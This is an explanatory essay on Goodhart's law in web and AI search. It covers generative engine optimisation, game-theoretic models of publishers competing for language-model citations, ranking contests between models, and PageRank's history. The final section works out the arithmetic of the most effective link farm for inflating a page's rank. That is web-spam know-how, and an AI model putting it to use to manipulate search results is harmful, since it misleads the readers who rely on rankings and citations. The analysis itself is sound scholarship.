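# Goodhart's law and AI search: what happens when web pages are written to be cited by language models

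## What is Goodhart's law, and where do AI answer engines use proxies?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people gain by scoring well on it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy in the 1970s, and people now apply it to school tests, hospital statistics and the evaluation of scientists. It also applies to web search. A search system cannot directly measure whether a page is true or useful, so it ranks pages by things it can measure, and writers want their pages to rank well.

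Answer engines such as ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews have given this old problem a new form. They search the web and return a written answer with links, called citations, to some of the pages behind it. They have a large audience. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of US adults reported using AI to find information at least some of the time. Publishers now write pages that they hope a language model, the text-generating program inside an answer engine, will cite.

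### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Around 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people and firms would hold at a given level of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone seemed enough to control the money supply. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) favours the explanation that banks, freed from the limits, competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed, which inflated the broad measure of money the Bank was watching. Critics blamed lax policy instead. A narrower measure of money went on behaving as before. Goodhart noticed that other countries had similar trouble in those years, and that the measure that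 failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had preferred as an indicator.

Goodhart generalized this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that any regular pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper containing the remark came out in 1976, and *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists the paper as the first reference to the law. The memoir calls the idea a "jocular footnote", and Goodhart adds in an encyclopedia entry, reposted by a banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. "Law" is therefore a generous name for a remark that describes only a tendency and doesn't specify how quickly or completely a pattern will fail.

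The shorter version that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that Strathern had examinations in mind. The more a good exam result becomes the expectation, the less well the exam distinguishes between students.

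Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had been making a related point since about 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who sort such failures into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that Campbell's law arguably came first. It holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples is the share of crimes that a police department solves. Departments under pressure to raise it could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the case, or offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some that the burglar had not committed. These practices made both the statistic and the justice process unreliable.

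The three statements overlap, but they describe different kinds of damage. Goodhart's describes the breakdown of a relationship between two quantities, which can happen without anyone cheating. The British banks were competing for customers and had no particular wish to distort the money statistics. Strathern's describes a measure that no longer distinguishes good from bad, and Campbell's adds harm to the activity being measured.

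All three effects can happen on the web. Suppose that pages with many incoming links tend to be trustworthy. If a search engine ranks pages by links, publishers start buying links, and the connection between links and trustworthiness weakens, as Goodhart would expect. The ranking then separates good pages from bad ones less well, which is Strathern's complaint. Campbell's kind of harm also requires the writing to get worse. Schneier and Donath (2024) give a likely case in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, where writers padded their material after a rumour that Google's ranking took account of the time people spent on a page. They suggest this may be why so many online recipes begin with pages of reminiscence.

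### Why search needs proxies

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people want but cannot measure directly. A page that recommends an office chair is good if the reviewer tried several chairs and reported honestly on them, and if the reader who buys the chair is still comfortable in it a year later. None of this is visible on the page. A magazine editor could call the reviewer or borrow the chair, but nobody can do that for the billions of pages in Google's index, so Google relies on proxies, including the incoming links and relevant keywords that Schneier and Donath mention.

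A ranking signal is any property of a page, site or link that a search system uses to decide what to show or cite. Wen and colleagues list keyword relevance, link structure, content quality and user engagement as the main kinds. The most famous signal is probably PageRank, Google's score based on the number and quality of the sites that link to a page. Even "content quality" is a proxy, because a system can only compute it from features it can detect.

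Schneier and Donath's 2024 claim that Google, unlike a human publisher, cannot read is less true now that a language model can summarise a review, flag it as vague, or compare it with another that contradicts it. But the model still has only text to work with, so it cannot determine from a review whether its writer ever sat in the chair or works for the manufacturer. Better reading improves the proxies without giving a search system access to the facts they stand for.

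### From question to answer

Wen and colleagues give the invented example of a user, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair, while a retailer called ErgoChair pays a specialist to get its products into the answer. All the large answer engines handle such a question in much the same way. They first fetch documents and then write an answer from them, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

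Some pages are excluded before Alice types anything. To appear in Google's AI search features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, a short extract, according to the guide for website owners that Google published in May 2026 (Google, 2026). OpenAI requires publishers not to block its search crawler, the program that collects pages, according to *Explaining GEO*, an overview for the marketing trade (Rijo, 2026). These requirements concern access, so a page can meet them whatever its quality.

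**Rewriting the question.** The engine rarely searches for Alice's exact words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT can turn a request into one or more search queries. Google calls this technique query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Alice's question might become "best ergonomic office chairs" and "office chair for back pain".

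The queries are already a proxy for what Alice wants to know. If none of them concerns durability, the engine may never find a careful page about which chairs fall apart. The model's existing associations also affect the queries. Rijo reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026, and in 21 of them the first search named a brand that the user had not typed. The sample is small and comes from one consultant, but it suggests that a brand's familiarity can stand in for its merit before the engine fetches any pages.

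**Retrieving and ranking pages.** In the general scheme that Wen and colleagues set out, a quick method such as keyword matching first collects a manageable set of candidates. A finer measure then puts these in order, and the top few (the "top k", where k is a fixed number) go on to the model. The finer measure often works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If q is the list for the query and d the list for a document, a common score is the cosine similarity:

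sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which should mean that the texts are about the same thing. Closeness of meaning is a proxy for relevance and doesn't measure truth, so an honest review of a chair and an invented one can get the same score.

Engines in daily use add further signals when they retrieve pages. Google uses the core ranking systems of its ordinary search to retrieve pages for its AI features, so the signals in those systems also affect which pages the model receives. ChatGPT sometimes sends its rewritten queries to outside search providers, as OpenAI explains in *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and then depends on their ranking signals.

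The model composes its answer from text that includes the retrieved passages, and it has to weigh one page against another. The proxies at this stage are features of the writing. Wen and colleagues mention statistics and authoritative formatting as features that publishers adjust to suit these systems. Such features often accompany careful work, but they are also easy to imitate, since anyone can put a percentage in a sentence.

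**Citing.** Finally, the engine adds links, but most retrieved pages don't get one. In Mohanadasan's conversations, ChatGPT cited 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. For Alice, a citation is another proxy, because a link beside a sentence suggests that the linked page supports it. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check.

The engine may retrieve ErgoChair's page without visibly using it, cite the page so that Alice sees a link, or name ErgoChair in the answer with a link to a magazine's review or no link. Rijo reports that Semrush, a marketing-software firm, found that engines often mention brands they do not cite. Counting citations therefore misses some of a company's appearances in AI answers, and a brand can be mentioned because of pages it does not own.

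### What publishers gain: SEO and GEO

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages or links so that a search engine ranks the pages higher. Higher rankings bring visitors, and with them advertising income or customers. Schneier and Donath describe SEO as a multibillion-dollar industry. Much of the work is harmless or useful. For example, Google asks site owners for clear structure, pages that its crawler can reach and less duplicate content.

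Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing or placing content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or name it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in November 2023. Others prefer "answer engine optimisation", and Schneier and Donath proposed "large-language-model optimization" for much the same thing. Rijo describes practitioners who add statistics, quotations and attributed sources to their own pages, seek reviews and listings on other sites, and adjust the settings that control what crawlers can fetch.

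The gain from GEO is less obvious than the gain from SEO, because a reader who has the answer often has no reason to click. When OpenAI launched its search product, it told content owners in *Introducing ChatGPT search* that they would have new opportunities to reach a broader audience. But for a newspaper that depends on visits, a citation is worth roughly the clicks it brings. ErgoChair benefits if the answer names its chair, even when Alice never opens a link. The incentive to do GEO is therefore probably strongest for sellers, which is a reason to be cautious about their pages.

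Wen and colleagues put the aim of GEO into formulas. They split optimised content into a "retrieval booster", which gets it retrieved, and a "ranking shifter", which changes the answer. Within a length limit, the publisher chooses the booster b to maximise E[Sim(q, b)], its average similarity to the questions q that people are likely to ask about the topic. The publisher chooses the shifter to improve the product's rank or exposure in the finished answer. Neither formula includes the quality of the chair. Wen and colleagues do not regard GEO as harmful in itself, and the maker of an excellent chair could use the same methods to help people find it. But the similarity score is now both the engine's proxy for relevance and the publisher's target, which is the situation Strathern's sentence describes.

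Google tells publishers that they don't need special files for AI systems, rewrites for machines or campaigns of inauthentic mentions on other sites. It also says that making separate pages for every variation of a query, primarily to manipulate results, violates its spam policy. It advises publishers to ask instead whether visitors would find their content satisfying. Google has an obvious interest in publishers believing this, and following the advice works only to the extent that Google's signals match visitors' satisfaction. Where the two differ, a publisher can do better by aiming at the signals. Companies such as Profound and AirOps sell services to raise a client's visibility in AI answers.

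### A ranked list and a single answer

A conventional results page would have given Alice a list of links. She could see who published each page and which entries were labelled as advertisements, and she could open three of them and find that they disagreed. If a page had reached the top by trickery, she might still reject it once she saw it. An answer engine gives her a conclusion, and unless she follows the citations, she relies on the model's comparison of the pages rather than making her own.

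Lists of search results were never neutral, and an AI answer can be better than the list. For "best skincare products for moisture", Wen and colleagues found Google's top results full of sponsored placements and premium brands, while the language model focused on ingredients and how they hydrate the skin. For an ergonomic gaming chair, Amazon's ranking largely reflected sales, reviews and paid placement, while the model gave more weight to criteria such as lumbar support. These two examples don't show how often answers improve on lists.

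Wen and colleagues worry that promotion can enter a written answer without the label that advertisements carry on a results page. A model may retrieve a review or blog post that contains promotion and repeat it as ordinary evidence. They also argue that a small change in what an engine retrieves can redirect the recommendations that many users receive, and that those users have little means of contesting the result because they can't see how the engine retrieved and ranked the pages behind it.

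## Why does a signal lose information when publishers aim at it?

A ranking signal such as a link count is useful because it varies with quality. Once publishers try to raise it, it also varies with their budgets, their skill and their willingness to cheat, and the search engine can't measure how much of a page's score comes from each. How much information the signal loses depends mainly on which publishers game it, and in some cases it loses none.

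### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a "regulator" who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it. In web search, the regulator is the search company. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law differ in what breaks the relationship between the goal and the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without misconduct. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a page with a very high score is probably both good and lucky. Suppose an office-chair review collects hundreds of links because a popular blogger liked its photographs. It will outrank a slightly better review that no blogger saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest variant to overcome, since an observer can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. This is little help to a search engine, because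 if all scores are equally noisy, the discount shrinks them in proportion and leaves the order of the pages unchanged.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a range where a signal no longer has its old relationship to what it is meant to measure. A page that mentions office chairs six times is probably more relevant than one that mentions them once, but the page with the most mentions on the web may be a warehouse inventory.

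In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, people find pages through a search engine and then link to them, so a link count that once reflected independent judgements can come partly to reflect earlier rankings. A related mistake is to select for a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when AI systems optimise an imperfect scoring model, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length can produce long answers that aren't informative.

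In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals causes the collapse, as when a retailer buys links. Manheim and Garrabrant compare some of these cases to a possibly legendary story in which British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A high rank is worth money, so a search engine that ranks by links is in effect paying for links. The word "adversarial" describes who causes the damage, which takes one of the other forms. A publisher can make the scores noisier, push a page to extremes that honest pages never reach, or change a feature directly without changing what it used to indicate.

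Even very basic signals can lose information this way. A classical axiom of search is that a page should score higher when it contains the words of the query more often. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) point out in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* that this axiom loses its justification when page authors write to rank higher, because the word count no longer shows what they would otherwise have written.

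### How much information is lost?

A small model, built on Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, puts numbers on the loss. Let

score = quality + other

where quality has variance 1 across pages and "other" is everything else that affects the score. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and "other" has variance v, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + v).

Suppose first that "other" is ordinary noise with variance 0.25. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.89, so the score is a good but imperfect signal. A page at the threshold of the top 1% has a score 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected quality is 2.33 × 0.89 = 2.08 standard deviations above the mean.

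Now suppose publishers also game the score by amounts that are unrelated to the quality of their pages and have a variance of 4. Together with the noise, this raises v to 4.25. The correlation falls to 0.44, and the expected quality of the page at the threshold falls to about 1.02, which is still above average. Noise and gaming now account for about four fifths of that page's lead over the average score, up from one fifth for noise alone.

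| Who games | Correlation of score and quality | Expected quality at the top-1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| Everybody, equally | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| Some far more than others, regardless of quality | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Better publishers more (gaming rises one point per point of quality) | 0.97 | 2.26 |
| Worse publishers more (gaming falls half a point per point of quality) | 0.71 | 1.64 |

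Gaming changes a ranking only when some publishers do more of it than others. If everyone adds three points to their score, the order stays the same and the publishers have spent their money for nothing. If better publishers game more, the ranking improves, because their extra effort widens the score gaps between better and worse publishers while the noise stays the same size.

According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, score and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so a higher score there indicates lower quality. Errors caused by gaming on the web could plausibly have such a tail, since most publishers do little gaming and a few can do an enormous amount.

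### Who games most?

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, explain why uneven gaming gets worse as the rewards grow. Each agent in their model has a natural action, which is what the agent would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines how cheaply the agent can exaggerate. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, a set of slides on later work, write the leading example of an agent's payoff as

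s · η̂(x) − (x − η)² / γ

Here η is the natural action, x is the action the agent takes, η̂(x) is observers' estimate of η after seeing x, s is the stakes and γ is gaming ability. Suppose η̂(x) rises by β for each extra unit of x. The agent then does best to exaggerate by βγs/2. If γ is the same for everyone, all agents exaggerate equally and observers can subtract the excess. If γ varies, the exaggeration varies too, and higher stakes magnify the differences. Observers respond by trusting the action less, which lowers β, but Frankel and Kartik find that higher stakes still leave them knowing less about natural actions and more about gaming ability.

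They also find that showing the actions to more observers can leave existing observers less well informed. This may apply to AI search. If answer engines adopt a signal that Google already uses, publishers have more reason to game it, and Google's rankings could get worse too.

The favourable case, in which better publishers game more, has its own literature. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, study two websites that compete for one unpaid link at the top of a search page. They consider only SEO that does nothing to improve the page. Site i has the score

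sᵢ = qᵢ + αeᵢ + εᵢ

where q is quality, e is effort spent on SEO, α is the effectiveness of that effort and ε is the search engine's measurement error. The site's payoff is its value per visitor, vᵢ, times its chance of winning the link, minus a cost of eᵢ²/2. Each site's best effort turns out to be proportional to v, so the site that earns more from a visitor spends more. If that is also the better site, a moderate level of SEO corrects some of the search engine's errors. If the worse site earns more, SEO makes the ranking worse.

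Either could be true of ErgoChair. Makers of better products can often earn higher margins, but so can deceptive sellers. Berman and Katona find that adding paid links favours the better site whatever the correlation. Visitors who meet a bad site first will keep looking and find the good one through its advertisement, which makes the top unpaid place less valuable to the bad site. This depends on visitors continuing to look, so it probably doesn't apply well to a reader who accepts a single AI answer.

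Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) also find, in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, that quality and gaming tend to go together on platforms that recommend content by engagement, once creators have adapted to the system. The favourable case is therefore worth taking seriously, though readers of a good article still have to put up with its clickbait.

### Gaming and real improvement

So far, publishers could disguise their quality but not change it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) make the same assumption in *Strategic Classification* and study how well a judge can do despite the disguise. In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better, and begins to use the number of books in admissions. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

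They describe this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f for accepting or rejecting the Contestant. The Contestant sees the rule and may change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains from changing its features if the change gets it accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what the Contestant deserved before any changes.

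Suppose the school wants families who own more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 units. A family will then buy just under 50 books at most to get in. If the school sets the bar at 150, families with more than 100 books buy the rest and pass, while those with 100 or fewer don't find it worth the money. The decisions are as accurate as they would be without gaming, although many families now own books they didn't want. The scheme works because every family faces the same price. If some families can get books for free, the school can no longer tell who started with more than 100.

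Hardt and colleagues show that a classifier's designer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of gaming costs, but that for general costs even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. On review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was inaccurate. They don't consider secrecy a robust defence because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions. Secrecy may also make gaming more uneven by giving insiders an advantage.

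Treating every response as gaming misses something. A publisher who learns that an engine favours original measurements might invent some, or might buy a tape measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a judge can get the tape measure. Their student has a limited number of hours and can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the two scores. Studying raises both, while cheating raises only the test score and copying only the homework score. The teacher can get the student to spend all the time studying if and only if

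(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and homework scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. Study raises each score 2/3 as fast as the dishonest method does, and the sum of the two ratios is 4/3, which is more than 1. If the teacher weights the scores equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student does best by studying. (With diminishing returns the right weights may differ, but suitable weights still exist.) If study adds only 1 point to each score, the sum of the ratios is 2/3. The student can then replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 20 minutes left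 over. No weighting can prevent this, nor can any more complicated rule under which higher scores never count against the student.

The same reasoning applies to a page reviewing chairs. Testing the chairs can produce measurements, photographs, links from other reviewers and returning readers, whereas a fraud has to fake each of these separately. An engine that combines several such signals may therefore reward real testing even when each signal is easy to fake on its own. Cheap machine-written text makes this harder, because it lets a fraud fake more in an hour.

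A publisher's position also affects whether it manipulates a signal. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who can choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, or improvement, which takes more effort but works reliably. Those who choose manipulation always include agents close to the threshold. On the web, these would be the publishers just short of being retrieved or cited. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, an economics paper, considers a judge who makes a metric somewhat harder to game. In its model, this never increases gaming when scores determine places in a ranking, as in search. It can increase gaming when scores determine prices, because market participants begin to trust the metric more.

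### What happens when publishers respond to each other?

Search engineers have long relied on the probability ranking principle, which is to list documents in order of their estimated probability of being relevant. This order is best for a fixed collection if each document's relevance doesn't depend on the other documents and all users value results in the same way. Researchers in competitive search study what happens when authors rewrite their documents after seeing the ranking.

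Suppose 60% of the people who search for "chair for back pain" want an office chair and 40% want an armchair. Pages about office chairs are more likely to be relevant, so a search engine ranks them first. If only the top place brings visitors, every publisher has a reason to write about office chairs, and eventually the people who want armchairs find nothing. An engine that sometimes put an armchair page first would do slightly worse today, but somebody would keep writing about armchairs. According to *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), Ben Basat and colleagues proved that ranking by relevance is no longer optimal once publishers respond to it, because it reduces the range of topics in the collection.

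Relevance ranking can also keep publishers changing their pages forever. *The Search for Stability* (2023) contains a simple case with two publishers. Both original pages sit at position 0 on a line, and the ideal page for the query sits at position 1. The publisher whose page is closer to the ideal wins a reward of 1, and a tie splits it. Moving a page a distance x from its original position reduces its publisher's payoff by, say, 0.75x². If both publishers move to 1, each gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so one of them would do better by returning to 0. The other can then raise its payoff by moving part of the way back while staying ahead. A small edit then lets the first publisher overtake it, and the competition starts again. Some publisher can always gain by changing only its own page, which means the game has no Nash equilibrium.

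Such cycles are not inevitable. In the earlier model from *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018), authors who keep making profitable changes under relevance ranking always reach an equilibrium. Stability seems to depend on what authors can change and what they lose by changing it.

Researchers have also run ranking contests between students. Each student receives a query and a starting document, edits the document, sees the resulting ranking and the rivals' texts, and edits again. According to *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), Raifer and colleagues ran the earliest of these contests and found that losers copied the documents that had ranked highest. This strategy is sensible because the students don't know how the ranking works and past rankings are their only evidence. Raifer and colleagues showed that it leads to an equilibrium. Goren and colleagues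 found that it also produces herding, which can reduce the amount of relevant material in the collection.

Mordo and colleagues compared a contest between students with contests between language models. The student contest had 15 queries, four players per query and seven rounds, while the model contests lasted 30 rounds. In both, successive winning documents became more alike. The models' documents were less varied than the students', and in a five-player contest between copies of the model Gemma 2, only about half the documents were still distinct by the end. Crowd workers nevertheless graded the models' winning documents higher for quality (2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, against about 2.1 for the students') and slightly lower for relevance. When the researchers told the models not to copy, variety increased but quality and relevance fell a little. The contests are therefore better evidence of a loss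 of variety than of a loss of quality.

The contests also suggest that some players are better at gaming a ranking than others. In the student contest, the best player for each query won 2.62 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times among the language models. If publishers all come to use similar models, they might become more equal at gaming and so do less harm to the order of results. But the competing models in each contest were copies of one system with different personas, which made them more alike than real publishers would be.

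An engine can discourage herding by mixing different kinds of result. Reinman and colleagues analysed two standard methods for this and found that neither guarantees an equilibrium. They conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between variety and stability, though they also construct ranking rules that reward variety and still lead to an equilibrium.

### Competing for citations

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extend this theory to answer engines. They treat the question and the documents as points in a space of meanings, much like the embeddings that engines use for retrieval. Publisher i begins with an original document xᵢ⁰ and chooses a document xᵢ to publish. Its utility is

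uᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

The attribution score rᵢ is the publisher's share of the credit, which can be read as its chance of coming first in the list of citations. The term d is a squared distance, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The factor λᵢ sets the penalty for drifting away from what the publisher originally wanted to say.

Real language models are too complicated for this kind of analysis, so Dekel and colleagues represent the engine's answer y as a weighted average:

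y = α · (mean of the k documents closest to the question) + (1 − α) · z

Here z represents the information the engine has before retrieval, and α is the weight it gives to retrieved documents. If k is smaller than the number of publishers, n, the engine resembles one that retrieves a few pages from the web. If k equals n, it uses every publisher's document, as might happen in a small niche.

Dekel and colleagues compare three attribution rules that all reward documents for being close to the answer, y. The distance between document i and y is dᵢ.

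- Winner-takes-all gives all the credit to the closest document and splits it equally in a tie.
- Softmax gives each publisher the share e^(−βdᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−βdⱼ). Closer documents get more, and a larger β brings the rule nearer to winner-takes-all.
- The linear rule gives 1/n plus m times the difference between the other publishers' average distance and dᵢ, where m is at most 1/n.

Publishers here aim at an answer that moves when they edit their pages, whereas the query in an ordinary ranking is fixed. Suppose three publishers have original documents at 0.5 on a line, the answer is the mean of their current documents, λ is 1 and the winner takes all. Their current documents are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the answer is at 0.6 and the middle publisher gets the citation. If the first publisher moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two, the answer also moves to 0.65, and the first publisher takes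 all the credit for a penalty of only 0.0225. The second publisher can then win in the same way by moving to 0.675, halfway between its rivals. The third can respond in turn, and the cycle continues without end, with smaller and smaller edits that each transfer the whole citation.

This game has an equilibrium, with all three documents back at 0.5, but the publishers in the sequence never reach it. Other games have none. One example has five publishers and λ at 0.9. One publisher's original document is at 1, the other four have theirs at 0, and the answer is again the mean. If all five publish at the same point, each gets a fifth of the credit, which justifies moving at most 0.47 from its original position. No point is that close to both 0 and 1, so at least one publisher would do better by returning to its original document. If one of the four is losing, it can move to the average position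 of the others, which brings the answer to that point and wins all the credit, for a penalty below 1. If those four are tied while the fifth stays at 1, the answer lies slightly above them, and any of the four can win outright by moving slightly towards it. The remaining arrangements fail for similar reasons. There is no equilibrium because, under winner-takes-all, a tiny edit can win or lose all the credit.

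The linear rule avoids this when the engine uses every document. Dekel and colleagues prove that whenever a publisher gains from an edit, a single quantity, called a potential, rises by the same amount. The potential can't rise forever, so publishers who make only edits worth more than some small minimum must eventually stop. The proof fails when the engine retrieves only some of the documents. Only retrieved documents then affect the answer, so a publisher whose document is retrieved and one whose document isn't affect each other's gains unequally, and no single quantity can match both publishers' gains. Dekel and colleagues give an eight-step cycle for that case, in which the engine retrieves the same two publishers' documents throughout. Softmax has no stability guarantee in either case. An engine that searches the open web always retrieves a small selection of documents, so none of the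 three rules would guarantee stability there.

In simulations with five publishers, winner-takes-all almost never reached a stable state, while softmax and the linear rule always did when the engine used all the documents. Yet winner-takes-all usually gave readers more relevant answers and citations. Publishers had to move close to the answer to get any credit, so their pages matched it but lost much of their own message. However, when the answer depended entirely on the publishers' documents and not on the engine's own beliefs, winner-takes-all gave less relevant answers than the other rules. Stability alone is of little use. A rule that gave every publisher an equal share whatever they wrote would be perfectly stable, because nobody would have a reason to change anything, but its citations would not indicate relevance.

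The best rule therefore depends on whose welfare counts. Dekel and colleagues find that winner-takes-all is best when publishers' welfare matters little, softmax when it matters a lot, and the linear rule when the weights are more balanced. These results are for points in two dimensions. The differences in welfare shrank when they added dimensions, and real embeddings have hundreds, so the choice of rule may matter less in practice.

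### What the models leave out

The model's most important omission is truth. Dekel and colleagues measure readers' welfare by how close the answer is to the question and how close the cited documents are to the answer. Like cosine similarity, these distances don't measure truth, so readers in the model are equally happy with an honest chair review and an invented one. The penalty for drifting is also unrelated to truth, so a fraud who moves towards an accurate page incurs the same penalty as an expert who moves the same distance away from one. Every page could repeat the same mistake and the system would still count as stable. The ranking contests didn't measure truth either. Crowd workers judged whether pages were relevant and whether they were valid, keyword-stuffed or spam, but nobody asked them to check the claims.

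Much of the work on competitive search also assumes that publishers make only harmless edits, which excludes the kind of damage Campbell described. In Dekel and colleagues' model, each publisher has one document, competes over one question and knows the rules. Real publishers have to guess the rules, and they can publish many new pages instead of editing an old one.

Even if the formula for readers' welfare included a term for accuracy, the attribution rule couldn't use it, because the engine can observe only text. Publishers would invest in accuracy only if it improved something the engine can observe, and did so with less effort than faking it. This is the same as Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition.

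## What did link-based web search show?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition comes from a model, but web search provides about thirty years of evidence on what publishers do when a signal is easier to fake than to earn. Links are the best-documented case. Search engines began using them to counter earlier forms of cheating, and publishers soon began faking links too. Links became the main target of cheating but always kept some value as a signal.

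### From keywords to links

Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so a publisher who wanted more visitors could add words. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that puts thousands of keywords on its home page in a colour that makes them invisible. The search engine indexes the keywords, and people looking for something else end up at the site. Publishers did the same with metadata, the descriptive text in a page's code that readers normally never see. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), by the founders of Google, reported that attempts to use metadata in web search had largely failed for this reason.

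Word matching also worked badly when nobody cheated. A standard method favoured pages whose words most resembled the query, which often meant very short pages containing the query and little else. Brin and Page saw a major search engine return a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks" for the query "Bill Clinton". In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its name.

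Google's answer was to use links. A publisher decides what its own page contains, but a link comes from somebody else, who in the 1990s usually had little reason to give it unless the page was worth visiting. A link could therefore count as an unpaid vote. PageRank gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves, and it divides a page's vote among all the pages it links to. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, Brin and Page's formula is

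PR(A) = (1 − d) + d · [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Brin and Page usually set d, the damping factor, to 0.85. They mistakenly say that the scores of all pages sum to one, which is true only if the first term of the formula is (1 − d)/N, where N is the number of pages on the web. With this correction, a page's score is the share of time that a "random surfer" would spend on it. The surfer clicks on links at random, but at each step has a 15% chance of getting bored and jumping to a random page.

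Link-based search could rank noncommercial pages highly. In Brin and Page's prototype, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, because it had a high PageRank. They remark that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying this result to its advertisers.

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which Page and Brin wrote with two colleagues, describes personalised versions of PageRank as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". In these versions, the bored surfer jumps only to chosen pages, such as a particular user's home page. The argument was that a page can score highly only if an important page, or many unimportant ones, link to it. A company might buy links on important sites, but "this seems well under control since it costs money".

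The ordinary version, in which the surfer may land on any page, came with no such assurance. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* warns that a simple program can create huge numbers of pages and inflate citation counts, and that any method which counts "replicable features" of pages is open to manipulation. The remark about cost proved too optimistic, because once a high place on Google was worth more than the links needed to reach it, their price no longer deterred buyers.

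### The arithmetic of a link farm

A link farm is a set of pages created to link to a target page and raise its rank. Because the bored surfer may jump to any page, every page has a small minimum score, however worthless it is. The farm's pages pass their minimum scores to the target through their links. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the best way to build a farm.

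Suppose k farm pages each link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody outside links to any of these pages. Let c be the damping factor, p the target's score and b the score of each farm page. Then

b = (1 − c)/N + cp/k

p = (1 − c)/N + ckb

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²p, and therefore

p = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / ((1 − c²)N)

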